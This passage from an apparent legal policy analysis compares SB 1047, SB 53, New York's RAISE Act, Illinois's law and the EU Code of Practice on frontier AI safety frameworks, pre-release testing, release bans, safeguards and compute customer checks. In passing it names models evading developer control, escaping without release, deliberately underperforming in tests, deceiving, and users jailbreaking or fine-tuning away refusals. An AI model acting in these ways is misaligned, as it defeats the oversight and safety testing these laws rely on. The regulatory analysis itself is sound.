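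The EU drafters' notes show that a wish for concrete requirements shaped the second draft, and complaints about prescriptiveness shaped the third. The final chapter has no such notes, but its recitals stress proportionality and credit for cheaper methods that work equally well. Cost and flexibility therefore probably counted against a fixed security level, though the appendix still provides something to check compliance against. SB 1047's wording could adapt to new threats and did not require the impossible, but it provided no clear test of compliance. SB 53 was a response to uneven reporting by developers, which a duty to describe one's security addresses more directly than a required security level would.

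A legislature could also require disclosure first and set a required security level later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first tell the government how they protect their weights. The requirements would then become stricter and more codified as models grow more capable, possibly using RAND's levels as the scale. The paper predicts that companies will need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to reach the top level.

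## The written safety framework

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework but lets them choose nearly all the safeguards in it, including those for securing model weights. New York and Illinois have adopted the same approach. SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE required a similar document, called a safety and security protocol, but also imposed duties that applied regardless of what the developer wrote in it.

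### How the duty works

Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a large frontier developer must write a framework covering ten topics. One framework can cover all its models. SB 1047 was stricter about timing and required a developer to have its protocol before it began training a covered model. RAISE as passed in June 2025 required a protocol before deployment, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

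The developer then publishes the framework on its website. It may remove passages where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 entitled the attorney general to see the unredacted protocol on request, and the first RAISE text gave New York officials almost the same access. SB 53 contains no such right, so California would have to rely on the attorney general's ordinary investigative powers. Redacted commitments presumably still bind the developer, because it must comply with the whole framework.

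The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It can also change the framework at any other time. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification and does not forbid changes that weaken the framework.

The 30 days allowed for publishing a change also leave a period when the public can read only the old framework. If a developer dropped a test from its framework on 1 March, released a model on 2 March without running that test and published the change on 30 March, it could argue that it had complied with the framework in force on the day of release. The state could reply that leaving the old version online was a misleading statement.

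Outsiders learn about compliance mainly from the developer's own reports. For each new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took under the framework. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A materially false or misleading statement about whether the developer follows its framework is a separate violation, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This defence does not cover breaches of the framework itself, even those caused by an honest mistake.

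In California, a developer that breaks its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation but allow up to $3 million for each later one. None of the three laws defines a single violation, so a developer that skipped the same test for five models might face one penalty or five. For a group above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

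The earlier bills allowed much larger penalties. RAISE as passed in June 2025 capped them at $10 million and $30 million, and the amendment cut both caps by nine-tenths. SB 1047 set its caps at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, which is also $10 million and $30 million for a model at the bill's $100 million cost threshold. SB 1047's penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, whereas SB 53 allows penalties for a breach that has harmed nobody.

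### What the document must cover

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* gives the ten topics as they now stand in California's statute book. A framework must describe how the developer approaches:

- using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
- setting thresholds to identify models with capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
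- applying mitigations, based on those assessments;
- reviewing assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- securing unreleased weights;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
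- organising its internal governance so that staff carry all this out;
- managing risks from its internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight.

The act lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves the content to the developer. No provision sets how low a threshold must be or how well a mitigation must work. A framework that contained no protocols would probably not comply, because the act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks.

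The next table compares the main items across the texts and shows how binding each one is. SB 1047 required the protocol to explain how the developer would meet the bill's other duties, so the SB 1047 column includes those duties where they overlap with the other lists.

| Item | SB 1047 | RAISE, June 2025 | SB 53, amended RAISE, SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Not listed | Not listed | Self-written | Qualified: the signatory must justify them |
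| Testing | Qualified: reasonable care | Self-written, but in detail and for named dangers | Self-written | Qualified: at appropriate points |
| Mitigations | Qualified: reasonable care | Qualified: "reasonable" | Self-written | Qualified: state of the art |
| Security of weights | Qualified | Qualified | Self-written | Fixed, with substitutes |
| When to shut down | Self-written | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
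| Role of outsiders | Not listed | Not listed | Self-written | Disclosure: whether they influence decisions |
| Who is responsible | Fixed: senior staff | Fixed: senior staff | Self-written | Self-written |
| Procedure for changes | Self-written | Not listed | Self-written | Self-written |
| Forecast of riskier models | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Fixed |

SB 1047's list, in section 22603(a)(3) of the text that AGORA reproduces, was shorter than the one in California's current law, SB 53, but more demanding. The testing procedure had to cover the model's derivatives, changes that others might make after training, and the possibility that someone would use the model to build another dangerous one. RAISE as passed in June 2025 had a similar list of dangers, including a model run with more computing power than the developer had planned for and a model that evades its developer's control.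 SB 53 lets developers choose which of these situations to test, but requires them to address some matters missing from the earlier lists, such as how they respond to incidents.

The three enacted laws differ slightly in the words that introduce the list. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the listed topics, while California's SB 53 requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm briefing, calls the frameworks required by the two states identical, which is true of the topics but not of this wording. A statement of general principles might satisfy California's law but not New York's. New York has also created an office in its Department of Financial Services with power to make rules under the act. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier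 AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), another law firm briefing, notes that SB 53 gives its administering agency no similar power. The New York office could probably specify how much detail a framework needs, but it would have a weaker legal basis for dictating the safeguards, since the act's examples of further rules all concern reporting and publication.

Illinois uses California's wording but delays the framework requirement until 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see the delay as time for developers to build compliance programmes. The delay also means that, during 2027, a large developer releasing a model must publish summaries of the assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois will not yet require it to have one. In practice, California already requires the same companies to write one.

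The EU Code (Samwald et al.) also requires a framework and specifies its contents in more detail. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define any risk tiers it uses, justify the point at which it considers the risk unacceptable, and outline the mitigations it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The signatory must give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of adopting it.

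In the Code's yearly review, the signatory assesses whether the framework is adequate for the models it expects to have over the next 12 months and whether staff have followed it, recording each departure and the reason. A serious incident or near miss can make an earlier review necessary, even if it involved another company's similar model. SB 53 also has a yearly review, but the law does not require these assessments or a record of departures from the framework.

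### What a regulator would have to prove

The standard for the framework changed three times between April 2024 and September 2025. To illustrate the effect, suppose a developer tests a new model's knowledge of dangerous biology with a multiple-choice quiz, gets a low score and releases the model. Its main competitors use both the quiz and a harder test that measures how much a model helps people with laboratory tasks.

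In April 2024, SB 1047 still exempted a model from most duties if its developer could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities. To challenge the developer's claim to have done so in the quiz case, the state would have needed evidence about the model, for example from experts who had used it to get the kind of dangerous help that the quiz could not rule out.

After the Assembly committee removed that exemption in June 2024, the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A regulator could now challenge the protocol itself by arguing that a low quiz score did not justify confidence in the model. Because assurance depends more on results than on effort, a developer could not be certain that its best effort would be enough.

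The August amendments replaced assurance with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of conduct in American negligence law. The state would have had to show that a careful developer would have done more than run a quiz. SB 1047 listed four considerations for the court: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. The competitors' harder test would have been evidence against the developer, but none of the considerations was conclusive. If the whole industry had relied on quizzes, the comparison would have helped the defence.

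The final version of SB 1047 would also have given the state ways to refine the standard over time. From 2027, a state agency would have issued yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, including more specific requirements under the developers' duties. Each developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed an annual statement to the attorney general, including an assessment of whether following the protocol might not be enough to prevent critical harm. SB 53 has neither provision. RAISE as passed in June 2025 kept part of SB 1047's approach. It required the protocol to describe "reasonable" protections, so a regulator could have argued that a protocol built around a quiz did not meet the requirement.

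SB 53 holds developers to their own written frameworks. If the framework promised the laboratory test, records showing that nobody ran it would prove a breach, without expert testimony about what careful developers do. If it promised only a quiz, the state would have no case for breach of the framework. The legislature found that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but SB 53 does not make due care a duty.

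A regulator can prove a breach more easily under SB 53 than under SB 1047, and can do so earlier because it need not wait for harm, but it has far fewer ways to challenge a poor safeguard. Legislators accepted this trade-off because developers know their own models best and a framework can change more quickly than a statute. SB 53's findings refer to using the industry's expertise and recognising leading practices.

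### Two frameworks: an example

Company A and Company B are both large frontier developers under SB 53, and their frameworks both cover all ten topics. In its framework, Company A promises to have an outside laboratory test every model's ability to help with biological weapons before release, and not to release a model until its safeguards block at least 99 per cent of a fixed set of dangerous requests. Company B says in its framework that it assesses biological risk by methods it considers suitable, consults outsiders where useful, and has senior managers review the results.

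Under pressure from competitors, Company A and Company B release similar models in the same month without outside tests. Company A has tested its model in-house for two weeks, and its safeguards block 97 per cent of the dangerous requests. Company B has tested for two days, and its safeguards block 80 per cent.

| Event | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Release without an outside test | Breach of its framework | No breach |
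| Release with the safeguards as they are | Breach of its framework | No breach |
| Transparency report | Must summarise its tests and disclose that no outsiders took part | The same |
| Statement that it followed its framework | False, and a further violation unless made reasonably and in good faith | True |
| Later weakening of the framework | Lawful, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days | Lawful on the same terms, but there is little to weaken |

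Company A took more care than Company B, but only Company A has broken the law. It faces penalties of up to $2 million if a court treats its two broken commitments as separate violations, and a false statement could add another $1 million. It can avoid the same liability next year by adopting wording like Company B's.

California could penalise Company B if it had left out a topic, published nothing or lied about its tests. New York could also object that Company B's account lacks detail. Company B might then publish a precise description of a two-day test by its own staff, which would satisfy New York without making the model safer. The independent audits in the Illinois act would not require a stronger test either, because the auditor checks whether the company complies with the act, not whether its promises are strong enough.

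Under SB 1047, Company A's demanding protocol would have put legal pressure on Company B, because it would have been evidence of what a comparable developer does. A demanding framework under SB 53 creates legal risk only for the company that writes it.

It is less clear how much SB 53 encourages vague wording in practice. A penalty of $1 million or $2 million is unlikely to determine how a company of this size tests its models, so lawyers would probably choose vague wording more from fear of a public lawsuit than from fear of the fine. Some companies also wrote vaguely before the law took effect. Google DeepMind, for example, had already recommended security "generally aligned" with a RAND level, so the law cannot be the only cause of such phrases. The low penalty also means that a company with a demanding framework may find it cheaper to break a promise than to delay a release.

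### What might keep the promises strong

SB 53 relies heavily on publicity. Company B has to put its vague framework on its website and disclose in its transparency report that no outsiders tested the model. Customers, journalists and the company's own staff can then compare it with Company A. If Company A weakens its framework, it has to publish and justify the change, so it would struggle to do this unnoticed. This pressure depends on readers being able to tell a strong framework from a weak one. The act's findings call for standardised and objective reporting, but the act prescribes no common tests or units, and companies may redact important details. Illinois requires summaries of risk assessments to be machine-readable, which helps a little.

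Companies also remain liable under other laws. SB 53 provides that its duties add to existing ones and do not limit anyone's rights or remedies, and the New York and Illinois acts contain the same rule. If Company B's model helped someone cause a disaster, the victims could still sue for negligence, and complying with a weak framework would not by itself protect the company. The victims' lawyers could present the framework as evidence of how little care the company took. But promising more also carries legal risk, because victims of Company A's model could point to tests the company promised and then skipped. Such a lawsuit also comes after the harm, and the victims would have to prove that better safeguards would have prevented it.

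The EU Code addresses the problem of the weaker promise more directly. Signatories must keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art", and the Code's recitals accept a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out the risk. If Company A's outside tests became the state of the art, Company B would have to match them or explain why its own methods were enough. The AI Office would read both frameworks in full, and the Commission could even order a model's recall, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains. CSET suggests that the Code's safety chapter may shape what the rest of the world expects of developers by serving as a minimum standard of practice.

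A company that sells the same model in Europe and California has good reason to write one framework for both. It would save work, and a visibly weaker Californian version would prompt difficult questions from the AI Office. But Meta has not signed the Code, and even a signatory could publish a less detailed framework in California than the one it sends to the AI Office, because SB 53 does not require the two to match.

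## Testing before release and the ban on unsafe release

A safety framework describes how a developer tests its models, but legislators must also decide whether the developer may release a model that does badly in those tests. They can require developers to test a model, to report the tests, and to withhold a model that is too dangerous, and they can impose any of these duties without the others. California, for example, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but does not forbid them to release a model if the results are bad.

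| | SB 1047, final text | RAISE, June 2025 | SB 53 and amended RAISE | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Required | Required through the developer's protocol | As the developer's framework provides | Required, to a set standard |
| Report | Outcome to the attorney general once a year | Test records kept on file | Public summary by the day of release | Full report to the AI Office |
| Withhold | If the risk is unreasonable | If the risk is unreasonable | Only if the developer's own framework says so | If the risk is unacceptable by the developer's own criteria |

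None of these texts makes a developer wait for government approval of a model's safety, as some proposed federal bills would.

### The early exemption in SB 1047

As introduced in February 2024, SB 1047 (State of California, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024) offered developers a way to avoid most of its duties, including the release ban. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which would exempt it from those duties. To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if critical harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The developer also had to allow for a margin of safety and for what outside experts could get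 the model to do by training it further.

Developers cannot test a model before it exists, so the bill let them compare a planned model with an existing one. A developer could make the determination if it expected its model to score lower on all relevant benchmarks (standard tests of ability) than either a model that already had a determination or a model outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. It then had to certify the basis for its conclusion to a new state agency. This suited companies some way behind the leaders, but a company training the most capable model yet could not use the comparison because no earlier model would have higher scores.

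The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) added that the new model must not have greater general capability than the model it was compared with. A developer that wrongly exempted a model in good faith still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. A developer that discovered the danger after six months of public use would have missed this deadline.

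If a developer could not make the determination before training, it could try again by testing the finished model. Until it succeeded, two bans applied. It could not start training if there was an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, would use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that a person would do so, but this ban did not mention harm by a model acting on its own.

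After an Assembly committee removed the exemption in June 2024, developers had the same duties for every model above the bill's thresholds, however weak the model turned out to be. The final text no longer banned developers from starting training, but its release ban covered any critical harm that a model would "cause or materially enable", including harm by a model acting alone.

### The final rule: assess, record, withhold

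The final text, which AGORA reproduces, required a developer to assess before release whether its model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer had to record the tests and results, as far as reasonably possible, in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests, and had to keep these records for as long as the model was available, plus five years. It also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

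A dangerous capability did not by itself rule out release. If a model could explain how to grow a pathogen but its safeguards reliably kept users from getting that explanation, the remaining risk might have been reasonable. Publishing the model's weights would have been harder to justify, since people who download weights can often remove the safeguards.

The records mattered because an expert needs them to interpret a test score. To judge a developer's claim that its model scored 12 per cent on a biology test, for example, an expert needs the questions, the instructions to the model, the tools it could use and the scoring method. The expert can then rerun the test and see whether better instructions raise the score. However, the bill did not require developers to publish these records. It had them report the outcome of the assessment to the attorney general in an annual compliance statement,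 possibly months after the release.

The ban covered the developer's own use of a model as well as its release. A company could train and evaluate a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but could not let its engineers use it for their work. Covering internal use was sensible because a model can escape its developer's control without being released.

### New York's ban and what replaced it

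RAISE as passed in June 2025 had a comparable ban. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The act also required test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. It did not separately require developers to assess a model, but a developer's protocol had to describe its testing procedure in detail. The attorney general could seek an injunction as well as penalties, so the state could have tried to stop a release before it caused harm.

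The definition of critical harm made this ban narrower than it looked. In an earlier version of the bill, also from the New York State Senate, harm by someone misusing a model counted if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The version that passed set three conditions:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the misuse was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities;
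- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

If a release carried a 1 per cent chance that someone would use the model to build a biological weapon, the developer could have argued that this misuse was foreseeable but not probable. A court might have read "probable" more loosely, but the wording still gave developers a good defence in cases of unlikely but catastrophic misuse, which were much of the reason for the ban.

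The 2026 chapter amendment repealed the ban along with the rest of the original article. Cooley lists this among the changes that brought New York into line with California. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) instead requires large developers to describe how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy it.

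New York's RAISE Act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. The penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), registration had opened by mid-November 2026, ahead of a deadline of 1 January.

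The amendment also removed the conditions about misuse. The *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American data policy think tank, notes that harm no longer has to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The amended act therefore covers rare misuse more clearly than the June version did, but it no longer forbids a release because of such misuse.

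### A report at release

SB 53 has no release ban either. According to AGORA's copy of the act, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report can contain little more than basic product information: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

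A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments. It can put all this in a system card or model card, the technical document companies often publish with a new model. New York copied these requirements almost word for word.

The report can come out at the same time as the model, so outsiders may have no chance to read it and object before release. A developer could report that its model gives serious help with biological weapons, release the model the same day and still comply with SB 53, unless its own framework ruled this out. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity would probably stop most companies from doing anything this blatant. The report is more useful after release, when researchers can compare its claims with the model's behaviour and the attorney general can act against false statements.

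A California Legislature analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and says it relies on transparency to ensure safety. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but it is less convincing against release bans like those in SB 1047 and RAISE, which specified no test and could have been applied using whatever testing methods were current.

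### The EU Code: a fixed procedure with the developer's own limits

The EU Code does forbid signatories to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each signatory sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. It must reach its decision by a procedure that Samwald and colleagues set out in detail:

1. Identify the systemic risks, including the four that the Code names, and develop scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
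2. Analyse each risk by gathering background evidence, evaluating the model, and estimating the probability and severity of harm.
3. Compare the findings with the risk tiers or other criteria in its framework, allowing a safety margin.
4. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
5. Report the findings and the reasons for the decision to the AI Office.

A signatory must complete the assessment before placing the model on the EU market. It also runs lighter tests at chosen points during and after development, and a bad result can trigger a fuller assessment.

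The Code suggests several methods for the evaluations in the second step, including question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations. One of the more informative methods, the human uplift study, compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. Another uses "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as a tendency to deceive, to study it. The signatory chooses the methods but must include some open-ended testing in case the model has abilities nobody thought to look for.

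Appendix 3 requires testers to try at least as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as the people likely to misuse the model could, and to guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Testers need adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must also test how well the safeguards withstand attack. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and it normally requires outside evaluators to take part. SB 53 allows a two-day test by the company's own staff if the company's framework does, but such a test would fall well short of the Appendix 3 standard.

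Each signatory defines its own risk tiers. For the four named risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. For biological weapons, a company might set one tier where a model helps novices complete half the steps of a laboratory procedure, and the next where it helps them complete nearly all. Because of the safety margin, the company might have to treat a model just below the higher tier as if it had reached that tier.

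Crossing a tier does not automatically stop a release. The framework outlines the safeguards that each tier requires, and the signatory then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory cannot proceed. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also act if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

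The signatory must send its report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify the decision to release the model, state what would undermine that justification and include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The samples help the Office notice when a reassuring score came from a poor test. A signatory acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report first. The Office can use the report to challenge the decision, but the Code does not require the Office's approval before release.

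The Code also contains a milder version of SB 1047's exemption before training. A signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it scores no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk. There must also be no materially different risk scenario and no other reason to expect a material increase in risk. This excuses the signatory from some duties, such as outside evaluation, but not from assessing the model. The Code's exemption relies on actual test scores, whereas SB 1047's relied on predictions.

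### Can anyone measure "unreasonable risk"?

Tests show what a model can do under certain conditions, but the American bans depended on how likely the model was to cause a disaster. A general-purpose model has no single use for a developer to test, and people find new ways to use it after release. Developers also have no long record of similar disasters from which to calculate a probability. Critics can therefore object that a developer has no way of knowing whether a release is lawful.

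The wording of the bans adds to the problem. Read literally, both SB 1047 and RAISE banned a release if an unreasonable risk existed, even if the developer had run every known test and nobody could have found the danger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) discusses New York's ban under the heading "Strict Liability", a term for liability without fault.

Negligence law offers a partial answer. Courts have long judged whether people took unreasonable risks, generally by what a careful person could have known at the time. If courts had read the release bans the same way, a company that missed an undiscoverable danger would have had a defence.

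In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If a precaution removes only part of the risk, the relevant comparison is between its burden and the expected loss it prevents.

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $1 million. Suppose more testing and better safeguards would cost $600,000 and remove nine-tenths of the risk. They would prevent an expected loss of $900,000, so releasing the model without them would be unreasonable. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, the same measures would prevent an expected loss of only $9,000, and the developer could reasonably omit them. Nobody can reliably say which probability is right for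 a new model, so a court should weigh the cost of the measures against the expected loss they would prevent, but the formula can't settle whether the release was reasonable.

But courts seldom do this calculation. They usually ask which precautions were available and why the defendant did not take them. Without proving the exact probability of an attack, a state could have argued that a developer acted unreasonably by skipping a well-known uplift study or ignoring its result. Common practice would have been relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios that could receive storm warnings, although most of the industry did not provide them.

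The comparison with negligence is less helpful before anything has gone wrong. In an ordinary negligence case, the court can examine an accident and trace its causes. SB 1047 would have been fairly close to that model, since its penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat. Under the June 2025 version of RAISE, New York could have sued earlier, when the main evidence would have been test results and conflicting expert opinions.

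Developers also need to know what the law allows before they release a model, and courts might take years to decide enough cases to tell them. SB 1047 would have required the state to issue guidance every year from 2027, but RAISE as passed did not. The EU Code gives developers a clearer answer in advance because it has them define their own limits in measurable terms. But two signatories can set different limits for the same danger, and the AI Office must then judge whether each has justified its choice.

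## Filters, staged access, attribution and customer checks

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model can often reduce the risk enough to release it. It can change the model, screen users' requests and the model's answers, or restrict who may use it. The EU Code gives examples of such safeguards, while the American state texts mostly leave the choice to the developer. SB 1047 also contained two less noticed duties, on tracing harm to a model and on identifying customers who rent enough computing power to train one.

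### The EU Code's eight examples

The Code requires signatories to use "appropriate" safety mitigations throughout a model's life. These must withstand attacks such as jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around the safeguards, and fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing. The Code gives eight examples of mitigations.

- **Filtering training data.** The developer removes material that could give the model dangerous knowledge or bad habits. The Code mentions data that might make a model's written reasoning a misleading account of how it reached its answer.
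- **Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs.** Software, often a second AI model, checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones.
- **Changing the model's behaviour.** The developer trains the model further so that it refuses certain requests or gives unhelpful answers to them.
- **Staging access.** The developer starts with vetted users and admits more as it learns how people use the model, or holds back the weights at first.
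- **Tools for others.** The developer supplies, for example, a filter that businesses can run in their own products.
- **Quantitative guarantees.** These techniques would establish with high assurance, and in numbers, how a model will behave. For large general-purpose models they remain largely a research goal.
- **Safeguards for AI agents that deal with one another.** Examples are identifiers that show which model an agent runs on, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents.
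- **Emerging methods.** The Code mentions ways to make a model's reasoning visible and to stop a model from undermining its other safeguards.

The Code requires none of the eight measures by name, but a signatory must tell the AI Office which mitigations it used, how they meet the standard and what their limitations are. One limitation the Code mentions is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. The signatory must also compare the risks with its safeguards in place to the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, so that the Office can see how much the safeguards reduce the risks.

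Signatories must take their release strategy into account, because some safeguards stop working once people can download the weights.

| Safeguard | Developer runs the model | Users run downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The model lacks the knowledge unless it gets it elsewhere | The same, until someone trains the knowledge back in |
| Input and output filters | The developer can check every request | Users can leave the filters out |
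| Training to refuse | Works until someone finds a jailbreak | Users can often undo it by fine-tuning |
| Staged access | The developer can restrict access again | The developer cannot take copies back |

A signatory that planned to publish its weights could hardly justify relying on an output filter alone.

The recitals also encourage precise safeguards, such as those that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. A filter that blocked every question about viruses would be simple to build, but it would also block vaccine researchers. Vetting laboratories and giving them fuller access would serve these researchers better, though the Code acknowledges that such precision takes more work.

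### How the third draft differed

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* committed signatories to safety mitigations that were "proportionate and state-of-the-art". Signatories had to reduce risks to acceptable levels, and then further "as appropriate". The commitment in the final code requires only appropriate mitigations that keep the risks acceptable. The state-of-the-art standard now appears in a recital, according to which appropriate measures will often have to meet it.

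Suppose most signatories use a filter that stops 95 per cent of known jailbreaks, and one keeps an older filter that stops 80 per cent. Under the third draft, that signatory would have broken the commitment even if the remaining risk was acceptable. Under the final Code, it can argue that an acceptable risk is enough. The AI Office would still have a good counterargument, since the recital accepts a less advanced method only if that method conclusively rules out the risk. But the Office would be relying on a recital instead of a commitment.

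The European Commission's announcement *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports that the chairs stressed the need to balance making measures specific enough for companies to know how to meet them with keeping them easy to update. The drafters had strengthened the reporting duties instead of adding key performance indicators, so they told companies in the draft not to expect such indicators in the final text. The Code therefore sets no minimum success rate for a filter, whereas Chinese standards include numerical tests of a model's content.

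### Tracing harm to a model

SB 1047's final text, which AGORA reproduces, required developers to take reasonable care, before using or releasing a covered model, to ensure that the model's actions and any resulting critical harm could be accurately and reliably attributed to it. This duty applied only "to the extent reasonably possible".

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a water company's network and shuts down its pumps. Investigators find the commands and the address of a rented server, but nothing that identifies the model. A developer that runs its model as an online service could search its logs for matching activity, if it had kept them and linked each session to an account. The bill did not mention logs, but complying without them would have been hard for such a developer. It could also have made its agents identify themselves to other computers, or added a watermark, a statistical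 pattern that software can detect, to the model's text. A few short commands would probably be too little text to carry a watermark, so the logs would matter more here.

The bill did not say how long developers had to keep such logs, so a court would have had to decide what reasonable care required. Long retention helps investigators, especially if they discover an attack months later, but it also leaves more private conversations for a thief to steal.

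Models with published weights are harder to trace, because the developer sees none of the requests and users can remove identifiers. Developers would have been excused from much of this tracing, since the duty required only what was "reasonably possible". But the attribution duty, unlike the shutdown duty, was not limited to copies under the developer's control, so a developer would at least have had to consider whether a watermark could survive in downloaded copies.

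Attribution would have mattered in court because SB 1047's largest penalties depended on actual harm or an imminent threat. The state would have needed to connect the harm to a particular model, and developers of other models would have wanted records to prove that theirs were not involved.

The EU Code has no equivalent duty, but some of its examples serve the same purpose. They include the identifiers for agents and, for monitoring after release, privacy-preserving logs that may use watermarks or metadata. According to a recital on serious incidents, companies need to prepare because the relevant information may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time they learn of an incident.

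### Checks on customers who rent computing power

SB 1047's other little-noticed duty fell on companies that operate large computing clusters, chiefly cloud providers. It resembled the rules that require banks to know who their customers are. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator needed written procedures to:

- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment, email address and telephone number;
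- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- record the internet addresses from which the customer managed the computers, with dates and times;
- keep records of these checks for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly the resources that the customer was using to train or run models.

Each time the customer came back for more computing on this scale, the operator had to validate the information and repeat the assessment. The bill mentioned verification for new customers only in passing.

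The operator did not have to refuse any customer, tell the state about a large training run, or check whether the customer had a safety protocol. Most transactions would have required little extra work, since a cloud company already knows a lot about a customer spending $100 million. The checks would have been more useful against a front company, whose stated business might not explain why it needed so much computing power.

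A customer could have avoided the checks by dividing its training between providers. A tenth of the smallest cluster covered by the bill, running at full speed, would take about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations. If the customer moved the partly trained model to a second provider halfway through, neither provider would have supplied enough computing to train a covered model. The bill did not require providers to compare their records. The attorney general could have requested both providers' records, but would first have needed a reason to suspect a connection.

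The developer's own shutdown duty did not cover copies outside its control. The cloud company's duty to be able to shut down a customer's resources partly filled this gap. If someone ran a downloaded copy on rented computers at this scale, the cloud company would have needed the ability to stop it, though this requirement would not have applied to smaller users.

Penalties for operators were low, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for each later one, with a total limit of $10 million for related violations. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 0.05 per cent of a $100 million computing contract.

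### Neither duty in the later state laws

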